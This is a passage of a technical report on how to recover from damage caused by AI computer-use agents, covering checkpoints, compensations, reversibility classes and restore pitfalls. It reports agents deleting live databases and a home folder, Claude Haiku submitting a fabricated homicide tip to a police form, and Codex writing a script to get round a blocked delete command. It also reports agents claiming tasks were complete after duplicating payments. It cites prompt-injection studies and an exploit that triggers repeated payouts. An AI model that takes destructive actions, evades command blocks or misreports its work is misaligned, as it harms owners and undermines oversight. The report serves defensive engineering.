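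In several cases, the agent treated live data as disposable. PocketOS's agent deleted a live volume it had mistaken for a test volume, and the agent in the Supabase case used a live database as a scratch copy. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup. An instruction to leave live data alone works only if the agent can tell which data is live.

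Blocking particular commands has a similar weakness. Grigorev told Rootly about a social media post in which someone had blocked the usual Linux command for deleting folders, and OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but it fits Grigorev's own conclusion that an agent working on a test system should have no access to the live one.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

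Published reports of agent damage are a biased sample. People write about an agent that erased a company's database in nine seconds, but rarely about one that overwrote a single file or about a rollback that worked. The reports also omit how many jobs agents completed without damage, so readers can't calculate an incident rate from them. Seven incidents would be a rate of 0.07% in 10,000 jobs, but 0.00007% in 10 million.

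The seven main cases also can't be used to rank AI models. Five involve Claude, but without knowing how much people use each model for this kind of work, we can't conclude that Claude deletes more data than its competitors. Gil mentions two people who said in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data, a production database in one case and almost all the files on a Mac in the other.

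Publicity may also have made recovery more likely. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. An employee replied that deletion by this kind of command was immediate and permanent. PocketOS lost its volume through the same command, but Crane's post attracted wide attention and Railway recovered the data. The two cases may have differed in other ways, but people whose accidents attract no attention may recover their data less often than the published cases suggest.

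Some reports also appear before anyone knows the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) called the destruction of PocketOS's database irretrievable, but the data was back within days. Others never give an outcome. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo wrote that Railway's agent had replaced a database's disk with an empty one, and later marked the thread as solved without explaining how.

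| Case | Recovery copies | Could the agent's credentials reach them? | What came back | Time | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Backups in the same volume; Railway's off-site copies | Same volume: yes. Off-site: apparently not | All data, according to Railway | About 3 days | Owner and provider |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Automatic snapshots; a snapshot only Amazon could see | Automatic: yes. Amazon's: no | The whole database, according to its owner | About 24 hours | Owner |
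| Replit, July 2025 | Checkpoints | Not reported | The database, according to Replit | Not reported | Owner and company |
| Supabase database, July 2026 | Backups and data in other places | Not reported | Part of the content | Not reported | Reddit post, unconfirmed |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Local Git history | Yes | No recovery reported | – | Reddit post, since deleted |
| Baude's notes, November 2026 | Dropbox's earlier versions | Apparently not | The deleted files | 2 days at most | Owner, through news reports |
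| Television edit, October 2026 | A backup that didn't work; raw footage | Not reported | Raw footage only | Premiere moved to 2027 | Unnamed sources; broadcaster denies that AI was the cause |

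## What can be done about effects that a snapshot cannot undo?

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got their databases back because a copy survived. A copy can't undo external effects such as a misdirected email or a payment. The owner can hold such an action until someone checks it, or make up for it afterwards with another action. Engineers worked out both methods decades before computer-use agents existed.

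### The output commit problem

Suppose the teapot shop's program saves a checkpoint at 12:00. A customer orders a teapot at 12:03, the program emails a confirmation at 12:04, and the server crashes at 12:05. The owner restores the 12:00 checkpoint. The shop now has no record of the order, but the customer still has the confirmation and expects a teapot.

Computer scientists call this the output commit problem. In 1985, Strom and Yemini dealt with it in distributed systems, where several computers exchange messages, by holding back any output until the state that produced it was guaranteed to be recoverable.

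There are two main ways to get that certainty, which Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, call checkpoint-based and log-based. In the shop, they would work like this:

- *Checkpoints only.* The program saves a new checkpoint at 12:04 and then sends the email. After the crash, it returns to 12:04, when it already had the order.
- *Checkpoints and a log.* The program writes the order to a log on disk and then sends the email. After the crash, it loads the 12:00 checkpoint and repeats the logged events, which brings the order back.

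In both cases the email waits only for data to reach the disk, which usually takes a fraction of a second.

But this rule protects against crashes and doesn't prevent mistakes. If an agent is about to email a file to the wrong person, saving a checkpoint first only guarantees that the system can return to the point just before it sends the email. Someone also has to check that the agent's output is right.

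### Holding output until someone has checked it

The simplest way to hold output is to let the agent prepare an action without completing it. It can write an email and leave it in the drafts folder, or fill a shopping basket and stop before paying. If the agent drafts emails to forty suppliers, the owner can check them all together.

Another way is to delay actions that can't be undone. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds after the user presses Send, which is long enough to notice a missing attachment. An agent's harness could hold messages for an hour, but this helps only if someone looks at them before they go out. A delay also doesn't suit work that depends on a quick reply, such as asking a supplier for a price before placing an order.

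The harness also has to recognise an output. This is easy if the agent calls an operation named "send email", but harder if the agent clicks on a screen, because one click may open a menu and the next may submit a form. Some web forms send what the user types before anyone presses a button.

### The false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police page that described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips from the public.

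The model filled in and submitted the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The website contained no description of the killer.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions does not block actions its author forgot to include, so a harness is safer if it blocks every submission except those to sites the developer has approved.

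According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. It therefore probably did little harm, though not because of anything Anthropic did. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and they called the delay unacceptable.

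Restoring the test machine to its pre-run state would not have removed the tip from the police website. It might also have erased the record of what the model did, which Anthropic needed to warn the police. Warning them was the only remedy left, and it would have come too late if detectives had already spent the summer looking for the witness.

Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but it has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This blocks all output to real websites, even harmless output, which is reasonable for a test but would make most computer-use agents useless in ordinary work.

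### Compensating afterwards

An agent can't always delay an action until the whole job has been checked. For example, an agent booking a trip can't ask the airline to hold a seat while it looks for a hotel and a conference ticket. It has to buy them one at a time, and a later purchase may fail.

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a method for such jobs in 1987, which they called a saga. A saga divides a job into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, that each take effect immediately. Each step that might need reversing has a compensation, so C₁ offsets T₁, C₂ offsets T₂, and so on. If every step succeeds, the system carries out:

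T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If the job fails after *j* completed steps, the system compensates for those steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Say the shop's owner asks an agent to arrange a visit to a ceramics fair. The agent books a hotel for €200, with free cancellation, and then a flight for €300, with a €40 cancellation fee. It then finds that the fair has sold out. It cancels the flight and gets €260 back, then cancels the hotel and gets €200 back.

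The owner has lost €40 but is otherwise roughly back where they started. A database rollback would have left no trace of the bookings, but here the hotel may have turned away another guest while the bookings stood.

A compensation can also fail. Suppose the airline's website returns an error when the agent tries to cancel the flight. For such failures, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested having another way to carry out the compensation or passing the job to a person. The agent could try again an hour later, use the airline's phone line, or ask the owner to do it. If the airline accepts cancellations only within 24 hours and its website stays down for two days, the owner loses the full €300.

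The harness therefore needs to keep a list, outside the agent's checkpoint, of completed steps, outstanding compensations and their deadlines. Otherwise, restoring the agent to a point before it booked a flight would also erase the reminder to cancel it, and the agent might book and pay for the flight again.

The order of the steps matters too. If the €300 flight is non-refundable and the fair sells out on one attempt in ten, booking the flight before the ticket loses an average of €30 per attempt. Booking the flight last avoids that loss, provided the hotel and the ticket are refundable. In general, an agent should leave the step it can't compensate for until everything else has succeeded.

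### Which actions can be undone?

The harness can hold back the right actions only if each action's reversibility is known in advance. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the stock figures | Act freely |
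| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the owner |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Booking a hotel with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing an employee's access to an account | Ask every time |
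| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing the customer list to a stranger | Never act without explicit permission |

For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions:

1. The system has a complete record of the earlier state.
2. Whoever is acting can already write that state back, without help from another person.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

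Suppose an agent changes the price of a £30 teapot to £3. The shop has a snapshot with the old price, and the agent has permission to edit prices, so it can restore the price exactly. But once a customer has bought a teapot for £3, the edit can no longer be fully undone, because correcting the price doesn't settle what the shop owes that customer.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools, which are operations that an agent can call, such as sending a message or editing a file. The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. R4 therefore contains about a fifth of all the tools and more than half of the 203 that can change anything.

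This doesn't mean that a fifth of agents' actions are irreversible, since an agent may read hundreds of files for every message it sends. A tool's class also reflects the broadest effect it can have, so a tool that can make any change to a database is in R4, even though Waghmare and Sufi reversed one such change by saving the old value first.

The classes are uncertain. AI helped to draft them, and the only human review came from Sufi, who rated 148 of the tools. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft. Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so even the matches don't independently confirm the draft.

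Where Sufi's ratings differed from the draft's, 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. The draft rated 31 of the reviewed tools restorable, but Sufi gave that rating to only two in total. One cause is disagreement over side effects. For example, editing a shared calendar entry may send a notification to ten people. Under the draft rules, the rating depends on whether the agent can restore the entry, while a stricter reader would count the notifications, which nobody can recall.

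Developers of MCP tools can attach their own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these don't solve the problem. Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels of 481 tools into their classes, and for 118 tools the result differed from their own draft class. The labels can't show that an action is compensable. For 20 tools, they would let the agent proceed without the approval that the draft classes require.

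### Would asking first have stopped attacks?

The classes can also help against hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They noted where their system would have stopped each run to ask for approval, without running the agent again.

The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the success could be linked to a particular action. A simple rule that asks for approval before any change, but not before reading, would have asked at 18 of those 29 actions. Once the agent has read data, the paper's own guard also asks before any action that could send data out, unless the owner has approved every destination. It would have asked at all 29.

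All 11 extra cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a way to send data out, which is reasonable because a web address can contain data. If an agent opens an attacker's page with a customer's password at the end of the address, the attacker's server receives the password. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, their guard also caught only 18.

The comparison supports checking web visits once an agent has seen private data. It doesn't show that the guard would have prevented 29 attacks, because nobody answered the prompts. An owner who approved every prompt without reading it would have allowed all of them.

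### When a snapshot erases a colleague's work

Even a file that nobody outside has seen can be hard to restore if someone has edited it since the agent did. Suppose an agent puts a wrong returns period into the shop's customer guide, and a colleague then corrects the phone number in another paragraph. Restoring the guide from a snapshot taken before the agent's edit removes both changes.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring such a file. The simplest puts back the whole saved copy. A more careful method first checks whether anyone has changed the file since the agent's edit, and stops if so. The third, a three-way merge, compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and now, so it can remove the agent's change and keep the colleague's.

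| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Erases the colleague's edit | Erases the colleague's edit |
| Restore only an unchanged file | Stops and keeps the current file | Stops and keeps the current file |
| Three-way merge | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Stops and keeps the current file |

Each result was the same for all four test files. They were small text files, and the edits came one after another, so the test doesn't cover two people typing at once or files such as photos, where a text merge doesn't work. But a single later edit is enough to show that restoring a whole file is unsafe. To use the merge, a harness has to save the file both before and after the agent's edit.

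Databases allow a similar precaution. To correct the teapot's price, the harness can send a command that sets it to £30 only if it is still £3. If a colleague has meanwhile changed it to £28, the command does nothing. Waghmare and Sufi found that such conditional commands restored the old value in their tests and left later changes alone.

In another test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact earlier state but destroyed that row. A recovery test that only compares the database before and after would rate this as perfect, so it also needs to check that later work survived.

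### Undo in graphical interfaces

An agent that works through the screen can also use an app's own undo command. This is often the best way to repair a mistake the agent has just made, such as deleting a paragraph, because it leaves everything else on the computer alone. But most apps undo changes in reverse order, so to undo an edit from ten steps ago, the agent usually has to undo the nine later ones too, and some of these may be the owner's. Many apps also clear their undo history when they close.

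Whether a user can undo a click may depend on details that aren't visible on the screen. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test web pages, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore command. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor, the kind with buttons for bold and italics, was lost in all three. The researchers controlled the browsers in different ways, so the browser may not be the only cause of the different results. An agent still shouldn't assume that it can safely close a tab because it reopened one last time.

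Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built TaskVM, which plans for undo from the start by marking each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM reverses what it can with ordinary clicks and typing, and warns about what it can't. A separate model call then reviews a new screenshot, so the agent doesn't check its own work.

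TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents failed in all of their trials (three for one, five for the other), but neither had a restore command. So few trials are only weak evidence that TaskVM's method works.

Yang and colleagues also showed 37 people the same recorded agent actions in TaskVM and in a chat interface. The participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more. Since the outcomes were identical, the extra trust came from the interface. That trust could encourage people to take more risks than they should with a system that failed in two of six trials.

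### Can an agent repair its own damage?

Someone has to choose and carry out the undo commands, merges and compensations. The agent could do this, since it is already there and works quickly. Two sets of experiments tested how well agents do it.

Li and colleagues built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on Linux desktops where an agent has already caused harm. The harms include lost data, exposed private information and wasted money. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general Slack channel instead of the accounting team's. In the researchers' example of a good repair, the agent deletes the message, checks who can open the spreadsheet, posts it in the right channel and tells the people concerned.

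This is good compensation, but it doesn't undo the disclosure, because a colleague may have read the spreadsheet before the agent deleted the message. Waghmare and Sufi would put this posting in R4 if any of the readers were outsiders, even though Slack has a delete button.

Li and colleagues tried to improve the repairs by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten plans for each task. A small model, trained on the 1,130 human comparisons of repair plans described earlier, then chose the plan to carry out. In another version, a larger model chose the plan using a written list of what people value in a repair. Human judges compared the repairs in pairs, and the researchers turned the judges' choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

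The trained model raised the rating by 120 points over Claude alone, and the written list raised it by 75. For a rating difference of *d*, the chance that judges prefer the higher-rated system is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

So judges would prefer the repair chosen by the trained model about 67% of the time, and the one chosen with the list about 61% of the time. Both are improvements, but a repair can be better than another and still leave half the damage in place. And because people agreed so little about what makes a good plan, a repair that most judges prefer may still be wrong for a particular owner.

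BackBench also assumes that someone has already detected the harm, because the agent is told at the start of every task that there is something to repair. In the police case, it took 81 days to detect and report the false tip, and even an excellent repair agent could not have started before then.

*Lost in Recovery*, the study of agents after errors, tested whether they go back without being asked. Its test, ReTRACE, works like this:

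1. An agent completes a task successfully, and the researchers save every action.
2. They repeat the task up to a chosen point and then have the same model deliberately take a wrong step.
3. The agent continues from there and has a limited number of steps to get back to the chosen point.
4. The researchers replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts only if the task then succeeds and the recovered screen matches the original.

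The replay catches hidden damage, such as a changed setting that doesn't appear in the screenshot. The table gives the share of cases in which agents went back without being told to.

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
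| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Most models did worse with more steps, probably because they carried on with the task and moved further from the earlier state. So the low rates don't measure how often agents leave damage behind. An agent that notices a wrong font and corrects it while continuing the task leaves no damage, but ReTRACE may count it as a failure to go back.

*Lost in Recovery* found that explicitly asking agents to recover raised their success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. UI-TARS, for example, succeeded in about 27–32% of short tests, depending on its settings. The paper concludes that many agents have some ability to go back but rarely use it unless told to. Even when asked, no model recovered every time.

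To help it carry out the explicit request, the agent received a screenshot of the state it had to restore and, in most versions, a history or summary of how it had got there. An owner who says "put it back as it was" usually has no such screenshot. The test errors were also only a few steps old and stayed inside a test machine, so the agent never had to recall an email or reverse a payment.

A poor recovery can make things worse. In one example, the agent tried to return to a font menu but ended up with another window covering it, then continued as though the menu were open. When the researchers added recovery attempts to full tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Neither change is certain, because each figure comes from only two runs and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. But the agents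 with poor recovery took extra actions without any measured gain.

Newer models have surpassed the ones used in both studies, so current agents may recover more reliably. Where a snapshot exists, though, it is the better tool for restoring files and settings, because it doesn't depend on the agent understanding its own mistake. An agent is more useful for work outside the snapshot, such as finding every channel where it posted the spreadsheet and drafting a message to the people affected. The owner should approve that message before it goes out, because a snapshot couldn't undo an apology sent to the wrong channel either.

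## Can restoring an agent cause new harm?

Restoring an agent from a snapshot can cause new harm because, unlike a restored photo, the agent starts acting again and may repeat an action it no longer has any record of.

### Paying Bob twice

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that has to send $500 to a man called Bob:

1. The framework saves a checkpoint.
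2. The agent makes up a reference number, say 7F3A, and sends it to the bank with the payment. The bank pays Bob $500.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt. The service returns a garbled reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The framework restores the agent to the checkpoint. The agent has no record of the payment, so it sends $500 again, this time with the reference 91C2.
5. The bank has never seen 91C2, so it pays Bob another $500.

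The reference number should have prevented this. It is an idempotency key, which lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the bank had received 7F3A twice, it would have paid only once.

Keys work well for a program that repeats itself exactly, because its developer can make it save the key before the first attempt or recalculate the same key from the same data. But a language model writes each request from scratch, and here the checkpoint is older than the key, so the restored model has no record of 7F3A to reuse. Even with settings meant to make its output repeatable, tiny rounding differences in the chips can change what it writes.

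Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent can cause a double payment, using Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in 10 of 10 trials with a restore and in none of 10 trials without one. With so few trials, the true rate of double payments after a restore could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. The researchers put each checkpoint just before the payment, so the test doesn't measure how often restores cause double payments in ordinary use.

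If Bob runs the receipt service, he can cause the same crash deliberately by sending the garbled reply, and collect another $500 each time the framework restores the agent. The bank's records would show several normal payments with different references.

### Using one approval twice

A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, an employee asks an agent to delete the data of a customer, Alice. Alice has requested this, so a manager issues a single-use approval and the agent deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. The agent still has the approval and no record of using it.

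If the server checks only that the manager's digital signature is genuine, the old approval still looks valid, and in the simulated test the agent reused it in both attempts. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it refused every attempt. Naming Alice in the approval would also help if the server compared that name with the request.

The server's list needs protection from restores too. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys, reported that a single-use key had reappeared after a restore from a snapshot.

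### A log that survives the restore

ACRFence is a proposed defence that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. The log would be separate from the checkpoint, so restoring the agent wouldn't change it. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log:

- If the agent tries to pay Bob the same $500 under a new reference, ACRFence returns the bank's first reply without paying again.
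- If the recipient is different, it blocks the payment and shows the earlier one. The payment can go ahead only as an explicitly separate attempt.
- If the agent is about to reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns it first.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem in experiments but had not implemented this defence. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could fool it. A mistake in either direction could be costly. For example, if Bob has sent two separate bills for $500 and the model takes them for one, Bob never receives the second payment.

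### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, identify five failures that can occur even when the restore works exactly as its developers intended:

- *Missing state.* The checkpoint records that the agent has checked a configuration file but doesn't contain the file. After a crash the original, unchecked file comes back, and the agent uses it.
- *Mismatched state.* The conversation comes from after the tests passed, but the files come from before the agent fixed the fault. The agent submits the faulty files.
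- *Changed surroundings.* The checkpoint contains a list of employees. One of them has since left, and the agent sends that person confidential documents.
- *A different second attempt.* A random selection of tests finds a fault just before a crash. After the restore, another selection misses it, and the agent releases the faulty software.
- *Forgotten actions.* The agent creates an access key for a cloud service and crashes before recording it. After the restore it creates a second key, and the first stays active with nobody keeping track of it.

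To measure these failures, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five products, 1,735 runs in total. They restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and repeated the later steps where necessary. The table shows the share of runs with each failure, and one run can have several.

| Failure | All runs | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
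| Missing state | 67.2% | 86.5% | 94.5% | 73.2% | 81.8% | 0% |
| Mismatched state | 28.2% | 0% | 0% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Changed surroundings | 11.4% | 28.5% | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 15.9% |
| A different second attempt | 67.7% | 65.7% | 79.5% | 63.4% | 79.3% | 50.4% |
| Forgotten actions | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

E2B had no missing or mismatched state because its snapshots save all the sandbox's files and memory at the same moment. The snapshots don't cover anything outside the sandbox, so if the harness runs on another computer and keeps the conversation there, restoring the sandbox could still leave it out of sync with the conversation.

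Hermes and Cline can restore a project's files without returning the conversation to the same point, so the files and the conversation often did not match. Restoring only the files suited the teapot shop's products.csv, but the conversation may still contain a test result for files that the restore replaced. The agent should therefore repeat its tests after a restore like this.

Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change the outcome of the task, whether or not it would have harmed anyone, so these percentages don't mean that two-thirds of restores cause damage. They built attacks from 30 of the failures, and all 30 worked, but they assumed that the agent was already following an attacker's instructions.

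The 2.3% figure for forgotten actions is probably too low for agents that send emails or buy things. Most of the test tasks involved local files, databases and simulated environments, so the agent had few outside actions to forget.

One of the paper's attacks shows how restoring an agent can cause harm when its surroundings have changed. An agent using Cline was setting up email forwarding in a test mailbox, and the mail service applied each new rule to whichever mailbox was open. The agent created the rule and then opened a real mailbox to read it. A hostile service then caused a failure, and the user rewound the agent to before it had created the rule. The agent created the rule again, but the real mailbox was still open, so the mail service began forwarding real emails.

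### Acting first or recording first

A developer might try to prevent double payments by choosing whether to record each payment before or after making it. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created and changed online resources. In each test, they caused a failure between the action and the record, then restored the agent from its latest checkpoint.

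When the action came before the record, 90 of the 96 workflows went wrong. The bank had paid Bob, but the agent had no record of it and could pay him again. When the record came first, 93 went wrong. The agent had a record of paying Bob, so it moved on without paying him.

Neither recording the payment first nor making it first works, because the payment happens at the bank, the record is on the agent's machine, and no single operation changes both. One always changes before the other. The usual solution to the output commit problem is to save the agent's state before it sends anything, but this leaves the same gap. After a crash, the saved state shows that the agent was about to pay but not whether it did.

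The failure rates are so high because the researchers placed every failure in the gap between making the payment and recording it. In ordinary use this gap may last only a fraction of a second, but it can be much longer if the agent waits for a receipt before recording the payment. Developers can shorten it by making the payment a separate step with its own checkpoint.

The harness can also record the payment to Bob in two steps. Before sending the request, it writes down the planned payment and the key it will use, and it adds the bank's reply afterwards. If a crash leaves a planned payment without a reply, the payment may or may not have gone through, so the harness can send the request again with the same key.

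### Restores that repeat random numbers

Bob gets $1,000 because the agent generates a new number when it should reuse the old one. Encryption can fail for the opposite reason. It needs new random numbers each time, but a restore can bring back old ones.

Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot that includes its memory can weaken its encryption, as *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) showed. Programs often prepare random numbers in advance and keep them in memory, so a machine started twice from the same snapshot may use the same numbers twice. In the paper's tests, Firefox visited a different website after each of two restores and sent both sites the same secret, unless the user had moved the mouse enough to add fresh randomness. Someone running one of the websites could then decrypt the user's traffic with the other, if they intercepted it.

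The Apache web server sometimes reused a random number when it signed messages to prove its identity. Each signature gives an attacker an equation with two unknowns, the random number and the server's private key. Two signatures made with the same random number give two equations with the same two unknowns, so the attacker can calculate the key and impersonate the server.

Asking the operating system for new random numbers may not help, because the restore also resets the system's random number generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases where Linux produced the same sequence each time it resumed from the same snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek therefore suggest taking fresh numbers from hardware or another source outside the virtual machine. Newer versions of Linux can refresh their generator when the virtual machine software reports a restore,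 but a program may still have old numbers in its memory.

This matters for agent sandboxes because users can start many of them from one memory snapshot. Before giving an agent a restored sandbox, a harness should restart any program that handles encryption keys or logins.

### Keeping the key outside the agent

The harness can prevent the second payment to Bob by choosing the key itself and storing it outside the checkpoint. It could use Bob's invoice number in place of any reference the model writes. The agent's second request would then have the same key as the first, and the bank would return its original reply. A key based only on the name and amount would also block payment of a second, genuine bill for $500.

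If the model changes the amount after the restore, a payment service that works like Stripe refuses the request, because the key already belongs to a payment with different details. The owner can then find out which amount was right. Services may not store keys forever, though, so restoring an old checkpoint can still be dangerous.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested keys after a different fault, where a request times out or returns an error and the agent can't tell whether it worked. The study covers 25,930 runs on simulated services with nine recent models. In runs with a fault, agents duplicated an action 28% of the time when only a few actions accepted keys and 4% of the time when every action did. When the first request was still on its way, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding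 "-retry1", and both retries caused a duplicate.

Li's agents usually reused their keys, but the restored agents in the *ACRFence* test paid twice every time. This is probably because a timeout leaves the first request in the conversation, while restoring an earlier checkpoint removes it. The 4% is therefore too optimistic for a restored agent unless the harness supplies the key.

An owner also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicated action. Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

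### Keeping a record of what has been used

A bank or approval server is a good place to record used keys and approvals, because restoring the agent doesn't change it. But the record also has to work when two requests arrive at almost the same time, for instance because the owner clicked "approve" twice.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested LangGraph, which can pause an agent until a person approves its next step. When 16 processes resumed the same paused agent at once, one approval caused the action to happen 16 times. The result was the same in all ten repetitions on each of two databases. LangGraph doesn't mark an approval as used until the approved step has finished, so any resume request that arrives while the step is running can reuse the same approval.

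Khan's first repair waited until LangGraph saved the person's answer to check whether the approval had already been used. This was too late, because the second process got an error only after it had carried out the action. The second repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before it starts the step, and the database accepts only one claim. When two processes competed for one approval, the action happened exactly once in all ten repetitions on both databases. The repair is off by default because looking at a paused agent can also claim its approval unless the request is marked as an inspection.

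### Checking again after a restore

A restored agent should treat its earlier conclusions as out of date. Before it continues, it can scan the files again, check who still works at the company, and confirm which mailbox is open. Wu and colleagues also recommend using exact names and times in anything the checkpoint saves. In their runs, they found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on the situation, including 222 uses of "now", which refers to a different time after a restore.

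Checking before a retry catches a payment that has gone through, but not one that is still on its way. Say the agent sends Bob $500 and the connection fails. It checks his account 30 seconds later, finds no payment and pays again. The first payment arrives a minute after that, so Bob is paid twice.

In Li's tests, the six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when it had already happened and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. Waiting before checking whether the action happened works well if the service guarantees a maximum delay. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, models that waited an hour still duplicated the action in 16% of runs. Using a stable key is faster and safer than waiting if the service accepts one.

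### Formal rules for resuming

Developers could apply these remedies more reliably if frameworks agreed on what resuming means. Khan proposes six rules:

- The agent continues from the last saved state.
- No action happens twice unless someone asks for a new branch, a separate attempt from the same checkpoint.
- On a new branch, a different answer from the user takes effect.
- The framework refuses to save an invalid checkpoint.
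- Each approval works once.
- The same saved data always leads to the same decision about which steps to repeat.

Khan tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated a finished step after a restore, contrary to its documentation. The final total in CrewAI's data still looked right because the framework had started again from the original values. If the step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice, but CrewAI's data would have shown one charge.

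LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat actions after a pause for approval, but after a crash it repeated a step whose result it had already saved. If the owner went back to an approval and changed the answer, LangGraph still used the first one. This happened in all 80 runs with two Claude models.

Khan also proved that a framework can't always distinguish an accidental repeat from a deliberate new attempt. If "approve" arrives twice, the network may have repeated the message, or the owner may want to try the purchase again on a new branch. If the two messages look identical, any way of handling them will be wrong in one case. The message therefore needs a marker, such as a branch number, that shows what the owner wants.

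DBOS, a system that saves the result of each step and reuses it after a crash, passed every test Khan ran on it. It took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval, but the extra delay probably matters little when a person has just spent a minute deciding.

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) goes further by describing a program that checks whether a restore is safe before allowing it. In the paper's example, a school approves the purchase of one laptop, and the agent authorises payment to a supplier. The agent then returns to a checkpoint from before the approval to compare another supplier. The checker has a record of which requests refer to the same action, and the agent can't edit it. The checker reuses the existing approval instead of creating another, and it won't allow a payment to the second supplier as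 well.

The researchers proved the core of this method correct with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In their tests, each check took between 0.11 and 53 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

The harder requirement is that every action must pass through the checker with a label showing its purpose. A click on a "Buy now" button has no label or key. If an agent crashes around the time of such a click, the harness should block another click until the owner has checked the shop's order history and, if the order isn't there, asked the shop whether an order is still being processed.

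## What if the damage is found late, or reaches the backups?

A restore needs a clean copy, one made before the damage, and the owner may not have one. Backup systems delete old copies to save space, so they may delete the last clean one before anyone notices a problem. An agent or an intruder with enough access can also delete the copies.

### How far back the copies go

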